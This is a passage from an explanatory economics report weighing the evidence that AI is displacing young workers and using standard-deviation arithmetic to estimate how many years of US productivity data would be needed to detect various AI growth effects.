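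A hiring slump in the technology industry could also explain the pattern. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, and firms that cut back usually stop hiring beginners first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen try to rule this out by comparing occupations within the same firm and month, so that a firm's general troubles affect all the occupations compared. They also find the pattern outside the technology industry. These results make AI a more likely cause but do not prove it, because a firm may cut junior programmers and keep junior salespeople for reasons unrelated to AI.

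Later evidence is mixed. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations in the US had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before the release. In March 2026, researchers at Anthropic found no rise in unemployment among workers in occupations exposed to AI, but they found that young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in those occupations, a result that was barely statistically significant. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the labor market as small and somewhat mixed.

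Even if AI caused the whole decline, that would be evidence that AI can replace some beginners, not that it speeds up growth. People in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce and earn less than their older colleagues, so replacing them would add little to total output.

### What the data could detect

The statistics easily rule out GDP growth of 10%, but they cannot yet distinguish a small AI effect from none. How long it would take to tell the two apart depends on how much growth varies from year to year for other reasons.

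Let *σ* be the typical size of this variation, as measured by the standard deviation, and *δ* the number of points AI adds to yearly growth. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the average of *n* years varies by only *σ*/√*n*. By a common rule of thumb, an effect stands out if it is at least twice as large as this variation:

*δ* ≥ 2*σ*/√*n*, which means *n* ≥ (2*σ*/*δ*)²

BLS puts labor productivity growth for 2021 to 2025 at 2.1%, −1.5%, 2.0%, 3.0% and 2.2%. The standard deviation is about 1.8 points, but it would be 0.5 without 2022, when the economy was still recovering from the pandemic. Five years are too few for a reliable estimate, so the table uses both 1.8 and a lower value of 1.

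| Points that AI adds to yearly growth | Years needed if *σ* = 1 | Years needed if *σ* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, just above Acemoglu's estimate | 400 | About 1,300 |
| 0.5, Cowen's guess | 16 | 52 |
| 0.7, Aghion and Bunel's estimate | 8 | 26 |
| 1 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | Less than 1 | 1.4 |
| 8, enough for Nadella's benchmark | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

A jump to 10% growth would be obvious in the first annual figure, and probably after two or three quarters. Cowen's half-point increase in growth could continue for decades without anyone being able to show it from this series alone. If Acemoglu is right, nobody will ever see the effect in the national figures.

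The formula is too optimistic in some ways. An effect of exactly the size in the table has only an even chance of passing the test in the time given. Raising the chance to about 84% requires an effect three times the variation, which makes the wait 2.25 times as long, or 36 years for half a point at the lower value of *σ*. The formula also assumes that AI's full effect arrives at once and that everyone knows how fast productivity would have grown without it. But it can be too pessimistic when an unusually bad year follows an unusually good one, as often happens and did after the pandemic, because averages then settle faster.

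By the same calculation, three years of data are too few to settle the dispute over a take-off. Average growth from 2023 to 2025 was 0.9 percentage points above the rate of the 2010s. An increase of that size takes about five years to stand out if *σ* is 1, and 16 if it is 1.8. If productivity keeps growing at 2.4% through 2027, the case that growth has sped up will be much stronger, but the figures still won't show whether AI was the cause.

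GDP is an even noisier signal in small economies. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026) shows Irish GDP falling by 7.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and rising by 10.2% in the second. These are quarterly changes, not annual rates. Several quarters of growth near 10% in the United States would be much harder to dismiss as noise. The first GDP figures for a full quarter after Astra's launch are due in early 2027.
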